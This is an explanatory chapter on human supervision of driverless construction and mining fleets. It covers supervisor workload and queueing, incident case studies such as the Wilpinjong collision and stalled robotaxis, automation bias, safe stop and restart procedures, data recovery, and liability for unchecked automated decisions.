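A machine with no operator in the cab still needs someone to deal with situations it cannot handle alone. A driverless truck may stop when its camera detects an object on the haul road, and a supervisor must then decide whether it is a rock or a sheet of plastic. Moving each operator from a cab to a screen would save little labour, so contractors want one supervisor to look after several machines. The number one person can supervise depends on how often the machines need help and how long each request takes to resolve.

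### How many machines one person can handle

The share of a supervisor's time that requests take up is

machines × requests per machine per hour × hours per request.

Take 14 machines that each ask for help once every two hours, and a supervisor who needs six minutes per request. The workload is 14 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the supervisor is busy 70 percent of the time. That sounds comfortable, but some requests arrive while the supervisor is still dealing with an earlier one. In the queueing model used earlier for truck checks, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is

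workload ÷ (1 − workload) × time per request,

or 0.7 ÷ 0.3 × 6 = 14 minutes. At seven requests an hour, between one and two machines are standing in the queue at any moment.

| Machines | Workload of a single supervisor | Average wait, one supervisor | Average wait, two supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 14 | 70% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 54 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
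| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit | 2 minutes |

Adding a second supervisor halves each one's workload but cuts the average wait by much more than half, provided both take requests from the same list. With three supervisors, the number Kajima had for 14 machines at Naruse Dam, the average wait at this request rate would be about six seconds.

The model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that the time they take varies widely, and that the supervisor answers them in order and has no other duties. Some of these assumptions are pessimistic. If every request took exactly six minutes, or if a machine waiting for help made no further requests, the average wait would be only about seven minutes. But supervisors also answer the radio, take breaks and need time to work out what is going on each time they switch machines, all of which lengthen the wait. A contractor can replace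 the assumed figures with records from the trial period, when operators are still in the cabs.

Robotics researchers use a related measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can run. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives it as (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time, where neglect time is how long a robot can go unattended before it performs unacceptably. With a neglect time of two hours and an interaction time of six minutes, fan-out is 126 ÷ 6 = 21 machines. A supervisor could manage that many only if no two machines ever needed attention at once. Measured limits can be much lower. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early experiment with simulated search robots in which the benefit of adding robots tailed off at about eight.

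Robotaxi companies have far higher ratios of vehicles to staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The staff respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. The ratio is hard to interpret without the request rate, which Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. If each response took a minute and staff spent 70 percent of their time responding, each car could make about one request an hour.

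### When every machine stops at once

The queueing model does not apply when one fault stops the whole fleet, because the requests are not independent. If a network fault stops all 14 machines, and each needs exactly six minutes of attention once the network is back, the last one waits 13 × 6 = 78 minutes for a single supervisor. Two supervisors would reach the last machine after 36 minutes, and three after 24.

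On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. SFCTA, the local transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve them by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars also held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

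Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account fits that view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and only after the blackout did it describe refining them to suit its current scale. A contractor who keeps a cautious check from a three-machine trial may have the same trouble when running 14 machines.

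Stopped machines can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, published a commentary noting that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff released them mattered. On a single-lane haul road, responding to the rear truck first doesn't help, even if its request came in first, because the trucks ahead still block it.

Few employers could afford enough staff to help every machine at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that about 19,000 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. Those operators would face 147,000 requests if all the vehicles needed help at the same time. A contractor therefore has to make sure that machines can wait safely, preferably out of each other's way.

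People also perform worse when several requests arrive together. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, gave 23 people two minutes to guide between one and four simulated cars through road works. As the number of cars rose, participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer, and their average workload score rose from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale. Workload was lower when they chose from routes that the software proposed (6.1) than when they drew the route with a mouse (9.7). Professionals might cope better, since the participants had no experience of remote control, but the simulation left out transmission delays, which could make the real task harder.

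Similarly, ten people drilling with a construction robot in *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) reported lower workload on all six measures when the robot worked semi-automatically than when they controlled it remotely. These scores measure how hard the work felt, not whether anyone would have noticed a mistake. Colley and colleagues also did not measure how often people accepted a bad route, although choosing from the software's suggestions relies most on people to reject bad ones.

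### The Wilpinjong collision

The supervisor's workload calculated above includes only the requests that machines send, and a machine that has not detected a problem sends none. In the collision mentioned earlier that trapped an excavator's driver, a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into the excavator without sending a request. This happened on 27 May 2019 at Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) gives the full account.

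The mine used bulldozers to push away the ground above the coal in parallel strips called slots. A supervisor in a trailer drove the first pass in each slot by remote control, and the dozer then repeated it automatically. A trainee was supervising the three dozers working that day, under instruction from an experienced colleague. The trainee's screen showed four camera views from the selected dozer and two small views from each of the others.

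The excavator worked behind the slots, at the foot of a rock face, and piled loose material into a ridge between itself and the dozers. At the start of the shift, its operator saw such a ridge behind slot 16. A production supervisor later sent him to build a barrier along the top of the rock face. After lunch he discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee and the trainer, but not where each dozer was. He believed all three dozers had moved to the southern end.

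He started again at 1.30 p.m. and worked his way south between the rock face and the ridge. About ten minutes later he passed the end of the ridge and entered slot 16, facing away from it, while a dozer was reversing towards him. The trainee had been watching a second dozer, about 50 m away, and had just switched to the third to find out why it had stopped pushing.

The dozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 m sideways, into the base of the rock face. The dozer then hit the excavator several more times because it had not reached its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, when the control system had detected its tracks slipping for five seconds. The excavator operator had tried to radio the trainee, but other radio traffic blocked the call. By the time he got through on another channel, the dozer had stopped. The operator was unhurt but needed help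 to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

| Safeguard | Why it did not prevent the collision |
|---|---|
| Ridge of earth | It was missing behind slot 16, and inspections had not picked this up |
| Position tracking | The excavator had no link to the dozers' system, and a damaged sensor on its boom had disabled its other tracking system |
| Direct view | Piled material hid the dozer from the excavator operator |
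| Planning talk | It did not establish that a dozer was working in slot 16 |
| Overview cameras | Staff had not reset them, and the picture shared a screen with other software |
| Supervisor | The trainee was attending to the other dozers |

A working boom sensor might have shown the trainee where the excavator was, but it probably would not have stopped the dozer. The tracking system raised an alarm when a vehicle crossed the edge of the dozers' zone, and the excavator had stayed inside it all shift.

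The control system also let a dozer make 12 passes before the supervisor had to reconnect to it. The investigators do not give the number of passes this dozer had made. If each pass took three minutes, the supervisor could ignore the dozer for 36 minutes, whereas the excavator reached slot 16 in about ten minutes. A lower limit would force supervisors to reconnect more often, but not necessarily to look. Train drivers have long had to press a pedal or button at intervals to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) notes that they learn to do this automatically, even when they are no longer alert. A better prompt would be a question that the supervisor can answer only by looking, such as which slot the excavator is behind.

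The mine had begun with one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 and had four by 2018. In its risk assessment, the mine did not consider whether more dozers required more safeguards. It identified collision-avoidance equipment as an option but judged it not reasonably practicable. After the accident, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that stops any dozer within 20 m of the excavator and any dozer whose slot the excavator enters. Another supervisor might have been watching slot 16, but this system does not depend on anyone watching. The NSW Resources Regulator now lists five critical controls for such collisions, and none of them is a person watching a screen.

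### Why people stop checking

The investigators suggest only that the trainee was busy with another machine, not that the trainee was inattentive. A supervisor with too little to do is also unreliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) reviews research showing that people cannot stay effectively alert for hours while watching for rare, unpredictable events. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) cites a finding that fatigue and mind wandering appeared after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving. *Exploring construction workers' attention and awareness in diverse virtual hazard scenarios* used eye tracking in virtual reality and found that attention to hazards declined as the experiment went on.

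People tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Using a less reliable machine does not solve the problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the system failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Automation bias, accepting a machine's answer without verifying it, can affect even an alert supervisor. The clearest experiment comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and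 from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The size of the effect may differ in normal work, because the researchers had made up the suggestions and few people would keep using a product that was wrong in 30 percent of cases.

An explanation from the machine may not help a supervisor catch its errors. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

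In a survey for *The Human Factor in Construction 4.0* (2026), Farooqui, Hassan and colleagues asked 33 American construction professionals what they would do in three cases where a digital tool disagreed with human judgement. Between 65 and 73 percent said they would verify the information. About a third chose to trust the tool in the safety and cost cases. The paper's text gives 3 percent as the share who would accept the tool's information without review, but its table shows that this figure applies only to the scheduling case. The true share who check is probably lower than the survey suggests, since people can more easily say they would check than do it when they are busy.

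### When a nominal review does harm

Samsami, drawing on earlier research, argues that a review can make a system look legitimate without controlling it. The reviewer takes responsibility but may lack the information, time or standing to exercise it. *Beyond Automation* (2026) warns that a doctor in this position can become a "procedural confirmer" of the machine's output.

For a single decision, though, a weak review is usually better than none. In the mammogram experiment, the suggestions alone would have been wrong in all 12 misleading cases, and even the inexperienced radiologists got about a fifth of those cases right. The greater danger is that people drop other safeguards because they trust the review. On a site where people stray towards a machine's path 100 times a year, an earth barrier might stop 95 of those approaches. If the contractor removes the barrier because a supervisor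 is watching, and the supervisor notices only 20, then 80 get through instead of five. With both safeguards, about four would get through.

Reviewers can introduce errors too. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

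These objections are much weaker if the contractor keeps the other safeguards whatever the supervisor's record, and can show that the supervisor catches errors. Several methods can help to show this.

### Fewer and better alerts

Even a useful alert takes attention away from something else. Chang et al. (2025) had 105 students with construction backgrounds lay bricks in a mixed-reality scene while drones flew around them. When an AI assistant announced each drone, participants noticed the drone after 7.3 seconds on average instead of 13.3, but they laid 28 percent fewer bricks. They rated how distracting the assistant was at only 1.8 out of 5, so a contractor should measure how alerts affect work as well as asking workers about it.

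Cutting unnecessary requests also shortens the queue. If better detection halved the requests in the 14-machine example, the average wait would drop from 14 minutes to about three. Software can then rank the remaining requests. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes a system that identifies which vehicles in a fleet probably need a person's attention and summarises what they are doing. Ranking would not have helped at Wilpinjong, however, because the system had no sign that anything was wrong in slot 16. Supervisors therefore still need time to check machines that seem to be working normally.

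### Planted errors and independent judgement

A contractor can test how well a supervisor reviews the software's answers by planting errors among them. The software occasionally shows a wrong answer, such as a route across a closed ramp, and records whether the supervisor rejects it. *The extended hollowed mind* (2025) proposes using this override rate and the time people spend on verification to measure whether they really check. If a supervisor rejects 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent. The contractor can use this estimate to decide whether the check is worthwhile. Planted errors also give a supervisor something to find in a month without real faults. The software must never send a planted error to a machine, even if the supervisor approves it.

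Another method is to make supervisors commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the person's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Anyone checking the record can then see when a supervisor correctly identified an object as a rock but switched to the wrong answer after seeing that the software had classified it as plastic. Samsami cites evidence that deliberately adding a step like this reduces overreliance.

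Making an independent judgement on each request takes time that a busy supervisor may not have. If it lengthens each request from six minutes to nine, the workload for 14 machines rises from 70 to 105 percent of the supervisor's time, and the queue never clears. Using it for one request in five keeps the workload at 77 percent, so it makes sense to reserve it for decisions that could injure somebody, plus a few others chosen at random. Telling supervisors plainly that the software makes mistakes takes less time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that this kind of warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

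### Stating the capacity as a number

The earlier advice to state review capacity for software agents as a number also applies to a fleet of machines. Samsami adds that oversight counts as effective only once somebody has demonstrated it, so the statement should include a test result. The contractor could write, "One supervisor may run up to ten machines, with no more than five requests an hour, and must reject at least 80 percent of planted errors." These figures are only examples, and a decision that can kill would need stricter figures or a safeguard that does not depend on the supervisor.

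If rain doubles the number of requests, the site can bring in a second supervisor or park half the machines. Otherwise the supervisor will probably keep up by spending less time on each request. Cutting the time from six minutes to two lowers the workload for 14 machines to 23 percent, which looks excellent on paper, so an auditor should check whether the catch rate fell too.

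## Stopping, restarting and correcting mistakes

Even a good supervisor misses some errors, and machines may act on one for hours before anybody notices. Suppose a driverless fleet is building an embankment from an outdated design file. It spreads ordinary fill where the current design has a strip of clean gravel for drainage. Stopping the fleet prevents further damage, but it doesn't remove the fill already in place, change the next loads on order or correct a schedule that lists the strip as finished.

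### The recovery procedure

A contractor can deal with all of these in eight steps.

1. Detect the fault. A roller driver would probably have noticed the missing gravel. NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) warns that without an operator's sight, hearing, touch and smell, a developing problem takes longer to notice and may lead to a more serious incident.
2. Stop whatever could spread the error. This includes the trucks, the roller that is about to bury the evidence, and any software that orders material or books crews from the progress record.
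3. Bring the machines to a safe stop, a halted state in which a machine cannot move again until an authorised person releases it.
4. Establish the true state of the site. Somebody measures the strip and digs a small hole to see what is there, because the system's own record is now in doubt.
5. Repair the site model and the plan. The strip changes from "finished" to "wrong material", and the planner checks that every route in the software exists on the ground, which was not so when the driverless truck hit the water cart.
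6. Correct the physical work, or get the engineer's agreement to leave it.
7. Release the machines in stages. If the fault is still there, one truck placing 50 m³ an hour will do an eighth of the damage of a fleet placing 400.
8. Record the cause, and look for the same fault elsewhere. Staff should save the logs before restarting, in case the restart overwrites them.

The fourth step is the easiest to skip, because the screen shows a complete picture of the site and every machine is idle. But if the old file also showed a drain in the wrong place, a new plan based on that picture could make an excavator dig through the drain.

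Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum suggests restricted operating modes after some less serious faults, which suits the seventh step. A truck might run at half speed, or only in daylight, until independent measurements confirm that the repair worked.

### Two trucks that had only paused

WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a recovery that went wrong at the third step. A trailer that provided wireless coverage for a mine's driverless trucks failed, and two trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost communications and could not resume by themselves, so they sent two operators to board them and drive them away.

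The trucks were still in contact with the system. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system had projected a "safety bubble" around each one to keep driverless trucks away. Staff gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. As the operators approached the trucks, somebody deactivated the last vehicle that had lost contact, and its bubble disappeared.

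Once nothing was holding the trucks, they resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into one truck's cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks restarted without anyone telling them to because their last command had remained active throughout the stop. Whoever deactivated the final vehicle restarted them without knowing it. The trucks were in "exception" mode, which ends when its cause disappears, not "suspended" mode. Lights on each truck showed the mode, but the operators did not look at them. WorkSafe WA adds that the trucks did not detect a person about to board, that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls, and that earlier communication problems may have made the operators less wary.

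If anything other than an authorised release can make a stationary machine move, such as a vehicle leaving, the network returning or a timer running out, the machine is only paused. Workers should therefore ask what would make a machine move before they approach it, because a light shows only its current mode. The term "safe state" can mislead them. The Department of Mines and Petroleum defines it as a condition in which a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues, whether the machine is running or shut down. A truck driving along an empty road could meet that definition and still be unsafe to board.

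WorkSafe WA told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also asked them to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control or in a "follow me" mode, so that nobody has to board.

### Who may restart a machine

Anyone on a site should be able to stop a machine, but only someone who can confirm that the reason for stopping no longer applies should be able to allow it to restart. Who that is depends on the reason, and the table shows one possible way to divide this responsibility.

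| Reason for the stop | Who agrees to the restart | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| People entered the exclusion area | The person who controls entry | Everyone who went in has come out |
| Communications failed | The supervisor and someone at the machines | Which vehicles lost contact and what mode each machine is in |
| A sensor or program failed | The person responsible for the system | The repaired function passed its tests |
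| The fleet built something wrongly | The engineer responsible for that part | The correction, or the decision to accept the work |

The supervisor can then send the release, but should not be able to replace any of these confirmations with a click, because a remote supervisor may not see a mechanic behind a wheel. Maintenance crews have long handled this risk with personal padlocks. Each person puts a lock on the switch that isolates the machine, and the machine cannot start until everyone has removed their lock.

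Requiring a manual release after every stop would be a mistake, because driverless trucks pause for passing traffic many times a shift and supervisors could not keep up with the requests. A pause is adequate for ordinary traffic if nobody approaches on foot. The machine needs a safe stop once somebody has to approach it, or when staff doubt the system's picture of the site.

### When stopping is dangerous

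Some tasks are more dangerous half done than finished. If a crane halts in the middle of a lift, the beam still hangs over the site, exposed to the wind. The controller therefore needs a planned end point for each task.

| Task | Danger of stopping at once | Better end point |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a beam | The load swings, or hangs over people | Beam on the ground, or securely fixed in place |
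| Pouring a wall | The next layer does not bond with the last | A joint that the engineer has approved |
| Tipping a load | The truck may topple with its body raised | Body lowered, on firm ground |
| Pumping out a pit | Water floods the pit | Pumps running under separate control |

With concrete, the crew also has a time limit. Suppose it pours a wall in layers that take 40 minutes each, and after 90 minutes a layer is too stiff to bond with the next. Each part of the wall is normally covered after 40 minutes, so a stoppage can last up to 50 minutes. If the software that controls the pump fails and the repair will take two hours, the crew has to decide early whether to run the pump by hand or form a joint. Waiting to see how the repair goes leaves less time to do either. Hot weather makes the concrete stiffen faster, and the concrete in the waiting trucks is stiffening too.

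These end points apply only if continuing is safer than stopping. A truck has to brake immediately if somebody is in its path, whatever it is carrying.

*Development of CPS Platform for Autonomous Construction* (Kasahara, Akinari and colleagues, 2024) describes Japanese earthmoving software that runs a prewritten cancelling routine when a user presses the emergency stop. The task scheduler passes the stop request to the program controlling the current movement, which interrupts the movement, runs the routine and reports back. The scheduler closes the task only after receiving this report, so the records cannot show a finished task while the machine is still moving. An excavator's routine could lower the bucket to the ground. Because the stop request has to pass through the software and the network, each machine also needs a stop that works without them.

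### The cost of late detection

The damage from a fault like the missing gravel grows with every hour the fleet keeps working. If it places 400 m³ an hour and removing the wrong material costs $50 per m³, the cost of removal is

400 × $50 × hours until detection.

A fault found after one hour costs $20,000. If nobody finds it until the end of a 12-hour shift, the crew must remove 4,800 m³, which costs $240,000. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of replacement gravel, idle machines and removing any good material on top.

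More frequent checks shorten the delay but also cost money. If faults begin at random times, a check every T hours finds them after T ÷ 2 hours on average. With a check that costs c, f faults per hour and damage of R dollars per hour, the lowest total cost comes from checking every

√(2 × c ÷ (f × R)) hours.

If a check costs $300 and the fleet develops one such fault every 500 hours, the best interval between checks is √(600 ÷ 40), or about 3.9 hours. Checks and removal then cost an average of $155 per working hour, compared with $265 with one check per shift and $320 with hourly checks.

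The calculation assumes that each check finds the fault immediately. If a laboratory takes three hours to report, the fleet does another $60,000 of damage per fault, which raises the average cost by $120 an hour, to $275. A test that costs twice as much but gives an immediate result would lower the average to $219 an hour, so paying for a faster test can be worthwhile.

The check also has to be independent of the fault, so it cannot use the same design file as the bulldozers. A surveyor should take the current drawing from the designer's records and measure from a reference point that the machines do not use. Somebody has to take a sample as well, because a survey measures only the surface.

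A hold point also limits the damage. It is a stage that work may not pass until a named person has checked and released it. If each layer of the embankment contains 1,200 m³ and nobody may cover it before the check, a fault confined to that area can cost at most $60,000 to remove. The fleet can keep working during the check if another area is available. If the result arrives one hour later, a fault that affects both areas would reach 1,600 m³ and cost $80,000 to remove. Dispatch software should enforce the hold, as it would for an unreleased slab.

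### Replanning after a breakdown

If a truck breaks down, the work already done may still be good, and only the remaining work needs to be reassigned. Researchers in Japan's Moonshot programme, funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), are developing teams of excavators and trucks that regroup by themselves, intended for disasters such as landslides that block rivers.

In *Performance-Based Earthmoving Team Organization Algorithm Enabling Task Completion under Changing Conditions*, Endo, Chikushi and colleagues put an excavator in charge of each team. The excavator estimates how much soil its team can move per second and calls in idle trucks if the job would otherwise miss its deadline. In their simulation, two excavators shared ten trucks and had 15 minutes to move 12,000 kg of soil from one place and 8,000 kg from another. Each truck was to carry 950 kg over 150 m at 4 m/s.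 Driving there and back takes 75 seconds, loading 35 and tipping 30, so a round trip lasts 140 seconds and each truck moves 6.8 kg a second. At this rate, two trucks can move the 12,000 kg in 884 seconds, just within the 900-second limit. If their speed halved after 400 seconds, the team would need a third truck to finish on time.

The researchers slowed the trucks after 400 seconds, and the teams called in more trucks. However, an excavator can measure its team's performance only after the trucks complete a round trip, so the measured rate did not fall until about 600 seconds. One team reacted before its estimate changed, because the late trucks had already pushed the expected finish past the deadline. On a site where a round trip takes 20 minutes, waiting for a complete set of measurements could cause a much longer delay.

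That test covered slow trucks, not broken ones. In another simulation, reported in JST's *Dynamic Collaboration System for Multiple Robots* (2023), a truck malfunctioned and the team regrouped successfully. *Design of a dynamic collaborative system in a single team*, by Kato, Sueoka and colleagues, presents a procedure for machines that get stuck or fail. *Negotiation Flow for Multi-Team Collaborative Sediment Transportation in an Unlimited Environment* simulates excavators that negotiate over how to regroup several teams. Small machines in the programme have also moved soil together, but JST's *System integration for emergency surveys of river channel blockages* (2025) lists cooperative control as continuing research and gives no result for regrouping real machines after a failure. The simulated teams also had spare trucks waiting nearby. A contractor without spare trucks can only hire one,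 move one from another job or delay the work.

Kasahara and colleagues make regrouping easier by giving every machine its own task. If one breaks down, staff need to stop only its task and any others that could cause an accident, and they can switch one machine to manual control while the rest continue. The tasks coordinate through a shared store of values, such as "truck in position". A value left over from before the stop could make an excavator empty its bucket where the truck used to be, so staff should clear or check these values before a restart.

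*Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* focuses on the schedule. A person describes a change in plain language, such as a worker arriving an hour late, and a language model updates a task's order, duration, start time, conflicts or available robots to match. A conventional solver then searches for the schedule that finishes earliest, with penalties for disruption from assigning different robots or moving start and end times. Completed and ongoing tasks keep their original robots and times.

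That last rule works for a late worker but not for every failure. If a robot breaks down halfway through a task, somebody has to close the finished part and enter the rest as a new task, or the plan will keep the work assigned to a broken machine. None of the listed changes reopens finished work that turns out to be wrong. The test would not have exposed this problem because it was a simulation that did not model the human workers, and window frames appeared on the wall once a robot had delivered them.

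### Cancelling or offsetting a wrong order

An agent may still be able to reverse an order after sending it. Suppose an ordering agent requests eight loads of gravel, receives no confirmation and sends the request again. The supplier now has two orders. If the agent cancels "the gravel order", the supplier may cancel both, leaving the fleet with no gravel to place in the morning.

A person should first suspend the agent's permission to place orders and ask the supplier what it has received, loaded and dispatched. They can then cancel the duplicate by its order number in one message. The contractor also has to undo anything else the mistake caused, such as a second booking at the gate or a crew called in to unload. If each request has a unique number that the agent reuses when resending it, the supplier's system can recognise the repeat and avoid creating a second order.

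Once the goods have shipped, the contractor can only reduce the cost of the mistake. Returning $12,000 worth of surplus pipe might cost 20 percent of its price, or $2,400. Storing it for three months until another crew needs it might cost $1,500, but this is cheaper only if the later design uses the same pipe and there is somewhere safe to keep it.

### Correcting built work

A command cannot undo built work, and removing it can cause new problems. If the fleet has covered the gravel strip with ordinary fill, digging out the fill may loosen good material on either side. Cutting out a faulty column removes support for the floor above. The engineer responsible for the design should therefore decide whether to accept the work, strengthen it or replace it. Accepting the work may be safest, but it changes the design, so the site model must show what was built.

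Before anyone removes a faulty part, the contractor needs to know what rests on it. *Skill Sequence Planning for Collaborative Multi-Robot Construction* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller, tested on a construction assembly task, that keeps a graph of building parts, their states and the relationships between them, and generates a new sequence of robot actions as those states change. A similar graph could help planners find the later parts that a fault affects, provided someone has first corrected the faulty part's recorded state. It would not show whether the structure can stand while a crew removes that part. An engineer needs to calculate that, and the structure often needs temporary props.

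The software should not be able to order demolition without a check. If a wrong survey caused the alarm, the work may be sound, and a second measurement costs far less than demolishing a good column. The crew should photograph and sample the fault before removing it, so that there is evidence for deciding who pays for the rework.

### Manual fallback and lost skills

Contractors often plan to return to manual work if the software fails. This is realistic only if the site still has people who can do the work, machines with usable manual controls, and traffic rules for drivers. If three supervisors run 14 machines and all three can drive, they can keep about a fifth of the fleet working. At Naruse Dam, the supervisors were hundreds of kilometres from the site. A contractor should decide beforehand which tasks have to continue, such as keeping a pit dry or finishing a pour, and keep enough trained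 people nearby to do them.

Automation also gives the people who take over from it less practice. An operator who used to drive 1,600 hours a year and now takes over for 2 percent of that time drives for 32 hours, many of them in conditions the software could not handle. Planning skills can fade as well. A foreman who has not sequenced a shift for two years may remember how to drive a roller but struggle to decide where it should go next.

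Gareth Topham, a functional safety specialist at the mining company Rio Tinto, told International Mining that people in mines deal with "degraded modes or unexpected situations" every day. Much of that work never appears in a procedure, so a contractor may not realise its value until experienced staff have left. Regular manual shifts would preserve some of the skill. To judge how much practice is enough, a contractor could give operators the same timed task every three months, such as digging a short trench to a set depth, and increase the practice if they become slower or less accurate.

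The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends both tabletop exercises and full drills for emergencies. Rescue crews need to know how the system works before they enter an autonomous area, and may need an escort from someone who operates the system. Crews can also use a drill to check whether the radios work and who has the keys.

Restarting automatic work needs as much care as stopping it. The department warns that staff must record changes to a work area before switching between manual and autonomous operation. A crew that worked manually for a day may have moved a ramp or left a trench open across a haul road. Until somebody surveys the area, the software's map will not show these changes.

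### Corrupted or hacked data

A failed disk, a faulty update or an attacker can damage data. In each case the contractor has to find the last correct version, but after an attack staff also cannot trust the screens. An intruder who can move a boundary in the data may also be able to make a moving machine appear stopped on screen. Staff should therefore halt the machines with controls that do not depend on the affected network, and confirm at each machine that it is isolated.

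*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA published with eight other agencies in seven countries, covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It lists risks including models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes. Drift is hard to recover from because there may be no clear moment when the system went wrong. If a model's estimates of soil volume have been getting worse for months, last week's backup has the same problem, and the contractor has to compare older versions with independent measurements.

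A restored backup lacks any changes made to the site since it was saved. Suppose an attacker alters the map on Tuesday, staff notice on Thursday, and the last good copy dates from Monday. That copy omits a trench that a crew dug on Wednesday. Staff have to add the genuine changes again, checking each against the ground, and mark everything they have not checked as "unknown". Before reconnecting the machines, they also have to close the route the attacker used and replace any stolen passwords, or the attacker can alter the restored map.

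The contractor can make mistakes easier to correct by keeping copies of files that nobody can alter over the network, and a log of who changed what. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. Comparing the hash with one stored elsewhere can reveal tampering, but a file that was wrong when staff approved it will still pass.

Any orders and messages the system sent between Tuesday and Thursday are also suspect. Somebody should phone the suppliers on numbers from the signed contracts, since the attacker may have changed the contact list as well.

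## Who is responsible when an unchecked decision goes wrong

A driverless excavator is digging a drainage trench beside a housing estate. Its site model shows clear ground, because it contains only the utility drawings the client supplied before work began. On Wednesday afternoon a surveyor finds a gas pipe crossing the line of the trench and uploads a new survey, marked "for review", to the project's shared folder. The software copies only approved files into the site model, and the designer who has to approve the survey has gone home. At 9.12 on Thursday morning the bucket cuts the pipe. The gas catches fire, burns a worker laying pipe and damages a neighbour's garage.

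In this invented case, the injury costs $400,000, the garage $60,000, the gas pipe $90,000, the excavator $50,000 and the delay $150,000, for a total of $750,000. Nobody reviewed the decision to dig there, but six parties could have prevented the accident.

| Party | What it did or failed to do | What it would say |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Let the machine dig without checking for new surveys | Its drawings showed no pipe |
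| Machine maker | Built an excavator that digs wherever the map is blank | The manual told users to keep the map current |
| Software supplier | Treated unsurveyed ground as empty | It never received the survey |
| Surveyor | Uploaded the file without phoning anyone | It delivered the file on time, to the agreed folder |
| Designer | Left the file unopened overnight | Its contract allowed five days for a review |
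| Client | Handed over incomplete drawings | It passed on everything it had |

### Five grounds of responsibility

The software can't owe anyone a duty or pay compensation, so responsibility has to fall on people and firms. They can be held responsible on five grounds, and each has to be decided separately.

Public law imposes safety duties, so a regulator can penalise a duty holder for exposing people to danger even if no accident happens. Only the firms that signed a contract can claim under it, so a contractor may be able to claim from its surveyor, but a neighbour cannot.

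Anyone harmed can claim in negligence, even without a contract, by showing that a party owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. A designer whose contract allows five days to review a file may have a defence to a contract claim, but may still be negligent if a careful designer would have opened a file about a gas pipe at once.

Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it does require a defective product, so a late review can't be the basis of a claim. Professional licensing doesn't provide compensation. A licensing board can suspend an engineer or surveyor whose work fell short, but it has no power over the person supervising an excavator unless they also hold a licence.

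### Britain and the United States

British safety law contains no special rule for driverless excavators and hardly needs one for this accident. The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 forbid work that may create a risk from an underground service unless somebody has taken suitable steps to prevent that risk, so far as is reasonably practicable. This applies whether a person or an automated system chose the position of the bucket. In a prosecution, the contractor would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. That would be difficult, because holding the excavator until somebody opened the file would have delayed the work by perhaps an hour.

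The client's answer is also weaker than it looks, because the client has to supply relevant information that it could reasonably obtain, as well as what it already holds. If one request to the gas company would have revealed the pipe, passing on an old drawing was not enough. The pipe layer, however, cannot normally claim compensation just because somebody broke these regulations. Since 2013, claimants in Britain have had to prove negligence in most such cases.

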